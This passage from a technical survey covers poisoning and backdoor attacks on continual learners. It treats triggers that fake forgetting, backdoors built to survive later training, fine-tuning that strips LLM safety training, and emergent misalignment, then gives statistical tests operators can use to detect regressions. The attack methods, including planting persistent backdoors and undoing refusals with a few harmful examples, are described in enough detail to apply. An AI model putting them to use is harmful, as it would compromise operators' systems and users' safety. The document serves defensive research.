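The attack needs a generator that is good enough for the operator to use but fails to copy the marks. If replay copies the data exactly, as a store of real examples does, every mislabeled example keeps its mark. The classifier then keeps its backdoor but still gets ordinary examples right, so the attack fails to cause forgetting. The attack also cannot work against learners that use no replay, such as EWC.

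Simple marks also remain in generated images. When Kang and colleagues used a white square in a fixed corner, the generator reproduced it about as often as it appeared in the training data. A new classifier trained on the generated images misclassified all marked test images. With the image-dependent marks, the share of marked test images misclassified fell to zero. Even when 90% of the training images carried such a mark, only 40% of the generated images did. Random variation alone did not prevent a generator from reproducing marks, since it easily reproduced shapes with random colours and positions.

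Newer image generators may copy more of the marks than the generative adversarial networks used in the main experiments. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) and *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describe attacks on diffusion models, a newer type of generator, in which the generated images pass a backdoor on to classifiers trained on them. Those attackers wanted the generator to reproduce the mark, so the results do not show what would happen to marks designed to disappear. If a better generator did keep them, the same poison would leave a lasting backdoor instead of causing forgetting.

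### Tasks that seem forgotten only on marked inputs

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, used a backdoor to make an old task look forgotten. They trained a network with EWC on five tasks and poisoned 1% of the data in one or more of the later ones, giving the poisoned images wrong labels and a small grey square in one corner. They then put the same square on some of the test images for task 1. The table gives accuracy on task 1 in percent.

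| Benchmark and poisoned tasks | No attack | Attack, no test images marked | 10% marked | 25% marked | 50% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, tasks 2 to 5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| Permuted MNIST, task 5 only | 97.8 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 91.4 |
| Split MNIST, tasks 2 to 5 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 76.1 |
| Split MNIST, task 5 only | 98.1 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

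An operator testing on ordinary images would see accuracy within 2 points of the clean run, and slightly above it in three of the four cases. Accuracy on task 5, the newest task, also stayed within 2 points.

The network handles marked and unmarked images differently, and the attacker only chooses how many to mark, although Umer and colleagues say that the attacker can control how much the network forgets. The figures imply that accuracy on marked permuted MNIST images was about 39% when the attacker had poisoned four tasks and about 85% when the attacker had poisoned only the last, so in the second case the mark failed to change most answers.

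A later version used a mark that people cannot see. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, poisoned 1% of the last task's data and tested penalty methods and generative replay. On Rotation MNIST, they marked every task 1 test image except the zeros, since "0" was the answer the attacker wanted. Accuracy on task 1 fell from 88% to 10% with EWC and from 95% to 11% with generative replay. The unmarked zeros make up about a tenth of the images, so the models must have misclassified nearly all the marked ones. Accuracy on the other four tasks hardly changed.

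The attack also worked on colour photographs. With generative replay on Split CIFAR-10, the model classified 99% of the marked images as the attacker intended, while its accuracy on the newest task fell from 95% to 92%. The 2022 study did not report accuracy on unmarked task 1 images after the attack, so the evidence that an attacked model would pass an ordinary test of the targeted task comes from the 2020 experiments.

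An attacker could probably use the same backdoor to make task 2 or 3 look forgotten by marking its inputs instead of task 1's, because on Rotation MNIST the network learned the mark from task 5 images and all five tasks use the same ten labels. The network can still do the marked task, and accuracy returns when the marks are gone.

Pawlak and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore has to reach the system twice, once to poison the training data and again to mark the inputs. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) describes a setting where one person could do both. A monitoring system keeps learning from a network of devices, and the attacker controls a few of the sensors. The attacker can then use an unusual pattern of readings as the mark, both in training and in use.

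### Backdoors that survive later training

Continual learning can erase a backdoor the same way it erases an old task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three established backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and found that the backdoors stopped working after two or three more tasks.

They then designed two backdoors that persist through later training. The "blind" version is malicious code that changes how the loss is calculated for every task. The "latent" version requires control over the training of a single task and puts the backdoor in the parts of the network that matter most to that task. Later training tends to change those parts very little. In one experiment, their parameters changed by 0.05 on average over the following tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen parts. Methods that protect the old task can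 therefore also protect the backdoor.

The next table shows results for the latent version on Split CIFAR-10, in percent. Attack success is the share of marked images that the model labels as the attacker intended. XdG uses a different set of neurons for each task, and A-GEM is a faster variant of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method.

| Method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Attack success |
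|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 81 | 80 | 90 |
| EWC | 86 | 82 | 90 |
| XdG | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| LwF | 88 | 83 | 90 |
| Generative replay | 64 | 63 | 89 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 88 | 93 |

The loss of clean accuracy was not always small, although Guo and colleagues describe it as minimal. XdG lost 8 points here, and on Split MNIST a small network with EWC fell from 100% to 91%. An operator used to scores near 100% would probably notice that drop but could not tell from it that the cause was a backdoor.

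The attack also worked on text. The attacker added a baseball player's name to some hockey posts and labelled them as baseball. Over ten tasks, the language model BERT gave the attacker's answer on an average of 93% of marked posts, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Both designs require the attacker to control the training code or the training of one task, so poisoned data alone is not enough. An attacker could gain this control if an operator builds on code or a pretrained model from an untrusted source.

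Guo and colleagues tested the latent backdoor in a task-based setting, and it may be much weaker in a class-incremental one, where the learner has to choose among all the classes it has seen. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, adapted the backdoor to learners that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. By the end of training, the backdoor succeeded on 78 to 85% of marked inputs when the learner knew which task each input came from, but on only 3 to 6% when the learner did not. In one class-incremental test, it also cut clean accuracy from 78% to 39%, a drop an operator would easily notice.

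Their own backdoor did much better, succeeding on more than 95% of marked inputs in the class-incremental tests, with clean accuracy within 2 points of the unpoisoned learner. The attacker controls training on the first task and chooses a mark whose gradient is similar to the clean task's gradient, so later training that preserves the task tends to preserve the backdoor too.

### An attack with 25 images

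Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025), in *Attack on Prompt*, showed that an attacker can plant a persistent backdoor with data alone. The attack targets prompt-based continual learners. These learners leave most of a large pretrained image model unchanged and learn small sets of numbers, called prompts, that steer the model towards the right answers. Most select a few prompts for each image.

In this scenario, each class comes from a different supplier, and one supplier is the attacker. The attacker alters at most 25 images of a single class, keeps their labels correct, and has no access to the victim or to the other suppliers' data. The attacker wants the learner to assign any marked image, from any task, to the attacker's class.

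Nguyen and colleagues tested six learners on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Attack success was between 94 and 100% in all but one case, and clean accuracy changed by about a percentage point at most. The exception was CODA-Prompt, where success was 98% with 5 tasks but 71% with 20. It combines all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so the clean prompts still influence the answer.

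Preparing the mark for later training made the attack much more successful. On a set of bird photographs, it worked on nearly 100% of marked images against one learner, compared with about 14% for an existing clean-label backdoor. The marks were three times as strong on the test images as on the training images, so they would be easier to see when the attacker used them.

### When to test, and with which inputs

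To catch delayed forgetting, an operator has to retest old tasks after every update, including updates with trusted data. A model can score well on a new task even if that task's data were poisoned, because the generator trained on those data has not yet been used for replay. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the forgetting appeared during the next task.

Testing a model on ordinary examples cannot rule out a backdoor, however many are used. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 of them, the operator can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar examples is below 0.1%. The model could still get every marked input wrong, because the test contained none.

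Guessing the mark is rarely practical. A three-by-three square can sit in 676 places on an MNIST image, and if each of its pixels is black or white, there are about 346,000 possible marks. A computer could try all of these, but not every faint pattern or every name that might appear in a post. Defences that look for signs of a backdoor can help, but attackers can prepare for them. When Guo and colleagues adapted their latent backdoor to two such defences, its success rate, originally 90%, stayed at 88% or higher.

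An operator who learns what the mark looks like can add it to old-task examples and test the model on them. They also need to run the test on a clean model for comparison, because some marks cause errors even in models that nobody has poisoned. When Nguyen and colleagues designed marks with a standard loss function, clean learners gave the attacker's answer on 34 to 97% of marked images. That share fell to zero with a different loss function.

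This test works best soon after the suspect update. Unlike delayed forgetting, which becomes visible only with later training, an ordinary backdoor may fade, so a test several tasks later could miss one that worked earlier.

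## Language models that keep a new skill and lose earlier training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, usually to make it better at one job. A company that fine-tunes a language model is updating a continual learner, even if it does so only once. The new task is the company's own job, such as writing database queries, and the company normally measures how well the model does it. The old tasks are everything the developer taught the model earlier, including general knowledge and, through safety training, refusing harmful requests.

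Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning a model on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers can undo much of its safety training. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible grade. Fine-tuning raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The GPT-3.5 fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents.

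Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless collection of everyday instructions and answers, also raised the share, but by less, to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% in Llama-2. Unlike the ten harmful examples, which were deliberate poisoning, the Alpaca runs had no attacker. Qi and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting or a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness could explain the Alpaca results.

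### The same update with and without poison

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat safety training as task 1 and the customer's data as task 2. They safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, 5,000 maths problems, or 10,000 programming problems. In the poisoned runs, harmful requests with compliant answers made up 10% of the data. The table gives percentages. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over three test sets.

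| New task | Task score: clean | Task score: poisoned | Harmful compliance: clean | Harmful compliance: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.4 | 94.5 | 6.2 | 78.3 |
| Maths | 24.8 | 22.4 | 66.0 | 76.7 |
| Programming | 20.7 | 20.1 | 46.4 | 86.9 |

The film-review result comes closest to a stealthy forgetting attack. Poison raised harmful compliance by 72 points, while accuracy on the new task fell by 0.9 points, a drop that could easily be chance with 1,000 test sentences. The maths and programming scores also fell by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. New-task performance therefore held but did not rise.

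In maths, harmful compliance was 66% in the clean runs and 76.7% in the poisoned runs, so poisoning added only about 11 points. An operator who blamed an attack for the 76.7% would have been mostly wrong.

This poison is crude, because pairing a harmful request with a compliant answer is like giving an old-task example the wrong label. The result should therefore be compared with the mislabelled examples in the image experiments, not with the subtly altered ones.

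Storing old examples again protected the model well. Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety examples with the original model's outputs and trains the updated model to keep producing similar outputs. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the model trained with DER complied with 1.7 to 5.9% of harmful requests, and its task scores were at most 1.6 points below the unprotected model's. However, it refused 9 to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% without protection.

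Other methods did less well. On clean data, EWC left harmful compliance at 44.8% after maths training, and after programming training it cut the task score from 20.7% to 8.5%. A-GEM, which corrects training steps that conflict with stored examples, kept harmful compliance below 2% on clean data, but it rose to between 7% and 17% under poisoning. Five of LwF's six main figures are the same at 10% poison as on clean data, which may reflect a copying error rather than resistance to poisoning. At 20% poison, its harmful compliance after maths training was 55.6%.

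A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can keep both the safety examples and the tests. Many of the tests are public, so customers can run them too. Han and Choi, by contrast, assumed in their image study that the operator had lost all the old data.

### Harmless data and steady general benchmarks

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of a rising task score in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data and tested them before and after. One dataset had about 7,500 maths problems, and the other had tens of thousands of questions paired with queries in SQL, a database language. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the SQL score, which measures word overlap with the correct query on a scale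 of 0 to 100.

| Model and new task | Task: before | Task: after | Harmful compliance: before | Harmful compliance: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 26.4 | 98.3 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SQL | 12.8 | 85.6 | 23.6 | 34.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL | 78.3 | 99.3 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 76.7 | 84.9 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
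| Mistral-7B, maths | 28.5 | 51.5 | 23.6 | 29.4 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 70.6 | 80.9 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

In all six cases, the model became better at the new task and slightly better on MMLU, but answered more harmful requests. An operator who tested general knowledge as well as the new task would still have missed the loss. (The study gives the Qwen SQL figure for harmful compliance as 21.8% in one table and 27.0% in another, but both are well above the starting point.)

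The rise in task score is expected here because the model is being compared with itself before it learned the task. The rise in some image attacks is more puzzling. No one had poisoned the data in these runs, and they show ordinary forgetting of safety training.

In a separate test, Zhang, Ma and colleagues deliberately poisoned Llama by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 95.5%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%. This shows that safety training can collapse without a visible loss of general knowledge. The training data included no useful new task, so the test doesn't show that a customer's task would improve at the same time.

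General benchmarks sometimes reveal a problem, but how much they reveal evidently depends on how the operator runs the update. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every parameter of Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop that would be hard to overlook. When they used 5,000 examples to train only a small LoRA add-on, harmful compliance reached 44.8% while MMLU fell by only 3 points.

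### A friendlier model that makes more mistakes

General benchmarks can miss a loss of refusals, and refusal tests may not reveal that a model has become less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They used 3,667 pairs of messages in which they had rewritten the model's replies to be warmer without changing the content. All five models scored as warmer on an automatic measure, so they had learned the new task.

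The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general facts, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Scores on MMLU and a maths benchmark also held up, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

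Ibrahim and colleagues then retrained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the original models. This suggests that the warm style caused the errors, since fine-tuning on those conversations did not usually cause them by itself. Instructing models to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but weaker effect, so the fine-tuned models may still have retained many of the facts they got wrong. The study involved no poisoning, and "forgetting" fits the loss of reliable behaviour better than a loss of knowledge.

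### One new-task score, different amounts of forgetting

Two models can learn a new task equally well, yet one can forget much more than the other. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and using software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers and learns from which ones succeed. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them substantially.

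A smaller experiment shows why this could matter for poisoning. A network was trained to classify digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Different sets of correct labels caused the network to forget different amounts of a clothing task it had learned earlier. Labels chosen to stay close to the network's existing outputs caused the least forgetting.

An attacker might therefore supply correct answers that differ as much as possible from what the model would have produced. These answers would pass a correctness check. Shenfeld and colleagues studied ordinary forgetting and did not test such an attack.

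The optimizer also affects how much a model forgets. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied language models with up to 12 billion parameters and changed one optimizer setting for the layer that turns a model's internal activity into words. In the seven configurations that trained stably, this removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting without making the models worse at learning the new material. Models with good scores on the new material could therefore forget very different amounts of their earlier training, even when the data stayed the same.

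### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles forgetting because training on one narrow task damages behaviour on others. However, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it in models that had never received safety training, so forgotten safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

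Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the effect to patterns of internal activity associated with a toxic character. In their account, narrow training strengthens a harmful way of behaving that then appears in many situations. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), compared harmful and aligned training in the same three narrow fields. Harmful training made four models give misaligned answers to between 17 and 35% of test questions, while aligned training rarely caused such answers. The harmful content of the data therefore mattered, which makes these experiments closer to deliberate poisoning than to ordinary forgetting. But the new task is itself harmful, so they do not show a useful skill improving while an attacker secretly removes an old one.

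In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage also varies across questions, so a test with only a few questions could miss it. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset but found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned. The freedom that Shenfeld and colleagues found in ordinary tasks may be smaller when models are trained on examples of bad behaviour.

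### Why refusals give way so easily

Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the forgetting to conflicting gradients, as in the one-step account. They found that the gradients for safety examples lie mostly in a few directions and often oppose those for useful tasks, even harmless ones. When they removed the conflicting part of each training step, Llama answered none of the harmful test requests after SQL training, and its SQL score was 98.0 instead of 98.3. They needed only one safety example to estimate which directions to protect.

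Guo, Chen and colleagues dispute that conflict is the main cause. They fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. Harmful compliance was still 53 to 71%, compared with 63 to 83% for random examples. Conflict usually made the damage worse but was not necessary for it. However, they ranked the examples before training, so conflict could have developed as the parameters changed.

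Their explanation involves curvature near the model's output. Training on 100 harmless examples raised the sharpness of the refusal loss elevenfold in part of the last layer and broke the refusals, even though safety training had left that loss much flatter than before. If flatter minima are safer, the refusals should have been harder to forget. A flat starting point was little assurance against forgetting, as in the image network, where starting curvature predicted forgetting poorly.

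The model could still recognize harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%. In one model, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between knowledge and the ability to apply it to a task. A model that retains the knowledge can still do harm if it answers dangerous requests, but the damage may be much easier to repair than the low test score suggests.

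### Nobody seems to have tested the full attack

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test the full attack on a continually trained language model. Such a test would alter the new task's data while keeping its answers correct, make the model lose a chosen earlier ability, and compare results on both tasks with those from a run on unaltered data. Research on the attack still uses small image models. For their 2026 study, Kluss and Bunzel ran 4,480 simulations, all on MNIST and Split CIFAR-10.

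The image methods do not transfer directly to text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. Replacing words may alter the meaning or look odd to a reader. A subtle attack is therefore harder to design, but it may still be possible because the same correct answer can usually be written in many ways.

Several studies share some features of a stealthy forgetting attack on a language model. Alssum and colleagues include a comparison with clean data and show the loss of an old task, but their poisoned data is openly harmful. The persistent backdoor in BERT involved a sequence of text tasks but was designed to add an error rather than erase an ability. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who floods a language model's operator with requests to delete information, instead of supplying training data for a new task. The repeated updates then damage abilities that nobody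 asked to remove.

Other poisoning studies show that steady general scores are weak evidence of clean data. *PoisonForge* (2026) used 1% poisoned data to make language models insert chosen words into their answers on particular tasks, while the models' general ability stayed steady. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B kept more of its general ability after training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, than after training on 1,000 clean ones. The study suggests that the poisoned set may have been more varied, but with only 100 questions per benchmark, small differences could also be chance. Both attacks planted new behaviour, so neither is evidence of a forgetting attack.

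### What developers test again

Developers re-test old behaviour when they release a new model, and they sometimes report that it has got worse. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 generally handled harmful and sensitive requests about as well as the company's previous models. Anthropic repeated its standard safety tests on the next version, Mythos 5.1. That model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved the responses of Mythos 5.1.

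OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling harmful requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. On a set of attempts to talk the models into helping with cyberattacks, it found that Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. The company also re-runs jailbreaks, which are prompts that got past a model's safety training. OpenAI calls this regression testing, which is effectively a test of old tasks.

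These comparisons can show that a model regressed but not why, because successive releases may differ by much more than one update and the previous release is not a clean reference run for the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove that the model is reliable in every setting.

When a customer fine-tunes a model, they create a new version that the developer could not have tested before release. For example, a customer who relied on Llama's refusal results from before the SQL training would have badly underestimated the risk afterward.

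## Testing earlier tasks on data kept aside

Testing the model on its old tasks would expose most of the attacks described so far. When Han and colleagues attacked the first permuted MNIST task, accuracy on it fell from about 90% to 60%, a drop the operator could have detected with a few dozen labelled images. It is harder to make sure those images are available and to distinguish an attack from the forgetting that clean learners also show.

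The US standards agency NIST (2025) writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that poisoning which degrades a whole model can usually be detected by ordinary measures such as accuracy, because the losses are large. It calls poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against". A forgetting attack on one task falls between these two. It leaves most of the model working but damages the targeted task broadly, so measuring accuracy on that task reveals it.

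### What to keep, and away from whom

The operator has to set test examples aside when the model first learns a task, since the data may be gone later. These examples must stay out of both training and replay. If the model replays its own test images, it keeps relearning their labels, and its score can stay high while it forgets the rest of the task.

The data supplier should not have the test images either. An attacker with copies of them could design the poison to preserve the model's answers on those images, much as Han and colleagues preserved its answers on whole tasks. Setting aside part of the supplier's delivery as the test set doesn't solve this, because the supplier still has the originals. At least part of the set should therefore come from a second source, even if that means collecting and labelling a few hundred examples in-house.

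The model cannot learn from examples kept aside for testing. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tried testing on old training examples instead. On a sequence of 20 photograph-sorting tasks, the lowest accuracy that old tasks reached averaged 0.5% on both training and held-out examples. The largest drops were bigger on training examples (80 points, compared with 65), probably because a model starts with a higher score on images it has trained on. Training examples can therefore be used to measure forgetting, though they slightly overstate it, as long as the learner doesn't also replay them.

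### How much loss is too much

The operator scores the model on every old-task test set just before and just after the update. The difference between the two scores on each set measures the effect of this update separately from that of earlier ones.

With that comparison, small losses can add up, because each version only has to be nearly as good as the last approved one. Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules for approving updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple rules they tried. An operator who tolerates a loss of 3 points per update could accept ten updates that each lose 2, and end up 20 points down without an alarm. An attacker who supplies several tasks could spread the damage out in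 this way, so the operator should also compare each score with the one from when the model first learned the task.

Clean learners also forget, and the amount varies so widely that no single limit suits them all. In the BrainWash experiments, Abbasi and colleagues recorded average losses on old tasks of 0.1 to 14.1 points after clean training. A fixed limit of 10 points would have rejected one clean run and missed 8 of the 15 cautious attacks at the lower noise level. A limit of 3 points more than the clean run's loss would have caught 13 of those 15 attacks and accepted all 15 runs with random noise of the same strength. These are single runs, and it is easy to pick a good limit after seeing the results, but most of the improvement clearly comes from comparing with a clean run.

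A clean reference run is hard to get because it needs trusted data for the new task, and an operator with plenty of that would hardly need the supplier. With a small trusted sample, the operator can train one copy of the model on it and another on a random sample of the same size from the supplier's data, then compare how much each forgets. Without a trusted sample, the best comparison is with the forgetting recorded in earlier updates of the same kind, provided nobody poisoned those.

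One clean run is not really enough, because the same training gives somewhat different results each time. Suppose five clean runs lose 5, 7, 6, 9 and 8 points on an old task. If such losses follow a bell curve, another clean run would lose more than 10.7 points only one time in 20. An operator with many tasks to watch may want a limit that a clean run would exceed only one time in 200. With five runs, that limit is 15 points. With twenty runs and the same spread, it would be 11.6. A 30-point loss is far above all of these limits, but an attack that adds 3 points to the usual 7 would go undetected, even with more test images.

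When the loss is over the limit, the operator keeps the old version in service while someone investigates the update. NIST describes an early defence that left out any training example whose addition lowered the model's accuracy. The same test, with accuracy measured on old tasks, might find a bad batch, but a single subtly altered image would hardly change the score.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, held back every retrained model for a two-stage trial on live data before full release. When retraining cost little, skipping the trial gave a better overall balance of accuracy and cost on 11 of 13 data streams. Models were also judged on recent data, so the trial could miss the loss of a task that no current user needed.

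It is better to set the limits before anyone has seen the update, since a team that wants to release can usually find a reason to excuse a 12-point loss. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices that use AI could include such limits in their plans for future changes, which the FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the agency recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned changes, how it will develop and validate them, and their expected impact.

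### An alarm for each task

Suppose a model scores 90% on each of ten old tasks, and an attack cuts one of them to 60%. The average falls to 87%, a drop that many clean updates also cause. If the other nine tasks each improved by a little over 3 points, the average would not fall at all. Detecting such a loss therefore requires a separate alarm for each task.

The average is also much harder to measure well enough. To compare accuracy $p_1$ before an update with accuracy $p_2$ after it, using two separate random samples, the operator needs about

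$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

examples in each. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, in a one-sided test that looks only for losses. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of the stated size. For a fall from 90% to 60%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 23 examples. For a fall from 90% to 87%, it gives about 1,400. In other words, 23 examples of the right task are worth more than a thousand spread over all ten.

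An 80% chance of detection still means missing one such attack in five. With 50 examples in each sample, only about one in fifty would go undetected. Small losses need many more examples to detect. The gradient-imitation attack in *PACOL* lowered accuracy on the first Split CIFAR-10 task by 2.7 points, and an operator using separate samples would need about 3,000 images in each to catch that reliably.

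### Scoring the same examples twice

The operator can do better by testing both versions of the model on the same examples. Suppose the old version gets 180 of 200 images right and the new one gets 170. If these results came from separate samples, a drop that large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would not raise an alarm.

The operator can also use the same 200 images to see which answers changed. Suppose the new version gets 14 images wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong. The other 182 don't help show which version is better. If the update had done no harm, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 14 or more losses would occur only 1.5% of the time. The statistician Quinn McNemar published this kind of test in 1947.

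Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test to check whether compression has harmed a language model. One form of compression lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by 0.8 points over 25,282 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.44 points, so the drop is less than two standard errors. Comparing the answers question by question reduces the standard error to 0.19 points, and a drop that large would then happen by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

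The number of examples now depends on how many answers change as well as on the size of the fall. If $\delta$ is the fall in accuracy and $f$ is the share of answers that switch between right and wrong in either direction, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\, f}{\delta^2}$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 87% because 4% of answers become wrong and 1% become right, the operator needs about 345 examples instead of 1,400. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, about 20% of answers would switch and the operator would again need 1,400, though only one set of that size instead of two. A worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows how easily people test too little. When accuracy differs by 2 points and 10% of answers switch, a test on 500 examples finds the difference about a quarter of the time, and a test on 2,000 finds it nearly 80%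 of the time.

Since only changed answers count, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping examples that are unlikely to change. In one large benchmark, nearly half the questions gave the same result in all ten slightly randomized runs of the original model. Removing them still left 86 to 89% of the questions on which compression changed the result. Dropping such examples looks unwise when testing for an attack, because poison may change answers the model was sure of, whereas compression mostly changes those it was unsure of.

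The same test can compare the updated model with one from a clean reference run. This is usually more useful than comparing it with the old version. Even a clean update causes some forgetting, so with enough test examples, a comparison with the old version would raise an alarm every time.

### Many alarms, and a test set that wears out

If ten independent alarms each have a 5% chance of going off by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm per update is 40%. An operator who gets false alarms that often will soon ignore them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten alarms, giving each 0.5%. The table shows roughly how many examples each task then needs for an 80% chance of detection. The last three columns assume that both versions are tested on the same examples and that 1% of answers change from wrong to right.

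| Fall in accuracy | Separate samples, one alarm (each sample) | Same examples, one alarm | Same examples, 10 alarms | Same examples, 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 23 | 22 | 42 | 61 |
| 90% to 80% | 155 | 75 | 140 | 205 |
| 90% to 85% | 540 | 175 | 330 | 480 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,400 | 345 | 650 | 950 |

With this correction, going from one alarm to 100 less than triples the number of examples needed per task. With ten alarms running, the 80 check examples per task in *Harness Continual Learning* would usually be enough to catch a fall of about 16 points.

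Kübler and colleagues propose an alternative, the max drop test. It finds the task with the most striking loss, then simulates how striking the worst loss among that many tasks would be if nothing had changed. In their simulations, it worked best when only one task had suffered, while pooling all the answers worked best when the damage was widespread. A Llama model compressed to 8-bit weights lost only 0.1 points of overall accuracy. The pooled test detected no loss (p = 0.21), but the max drop test did (p = 0.014). With 17 comparisons in the study, one such result could be luck.

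The same problem arises within a task. If one class out of ten drops from 90% to 60%, accuracy on the whole task falls by only 3 points. Separate scores for each class would show the loss, but ten tasks of ten classes would need 100 alarms. With that many alarms, catching a 30-point fall in any one class takes about 61 examples per class, or 6,100 in all. The operator can't keep dividing the data into smaller groups indefinitely, so an attacker can target a group smaller than any the operator tests, such as one kind of dog within the class of dogs. NIST cites an impossibility result for attacks on such subpopulations.

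An alarm may also stay silent because the test set is too small to detect a loss. Under a stricter rule, the operator accepts an update only if the results show that the loss is smaller than some limit. If a harmless update changes 5% of answers, with gains and losses balancing, a test on 345 examples has an 80% chance of showing that accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points.

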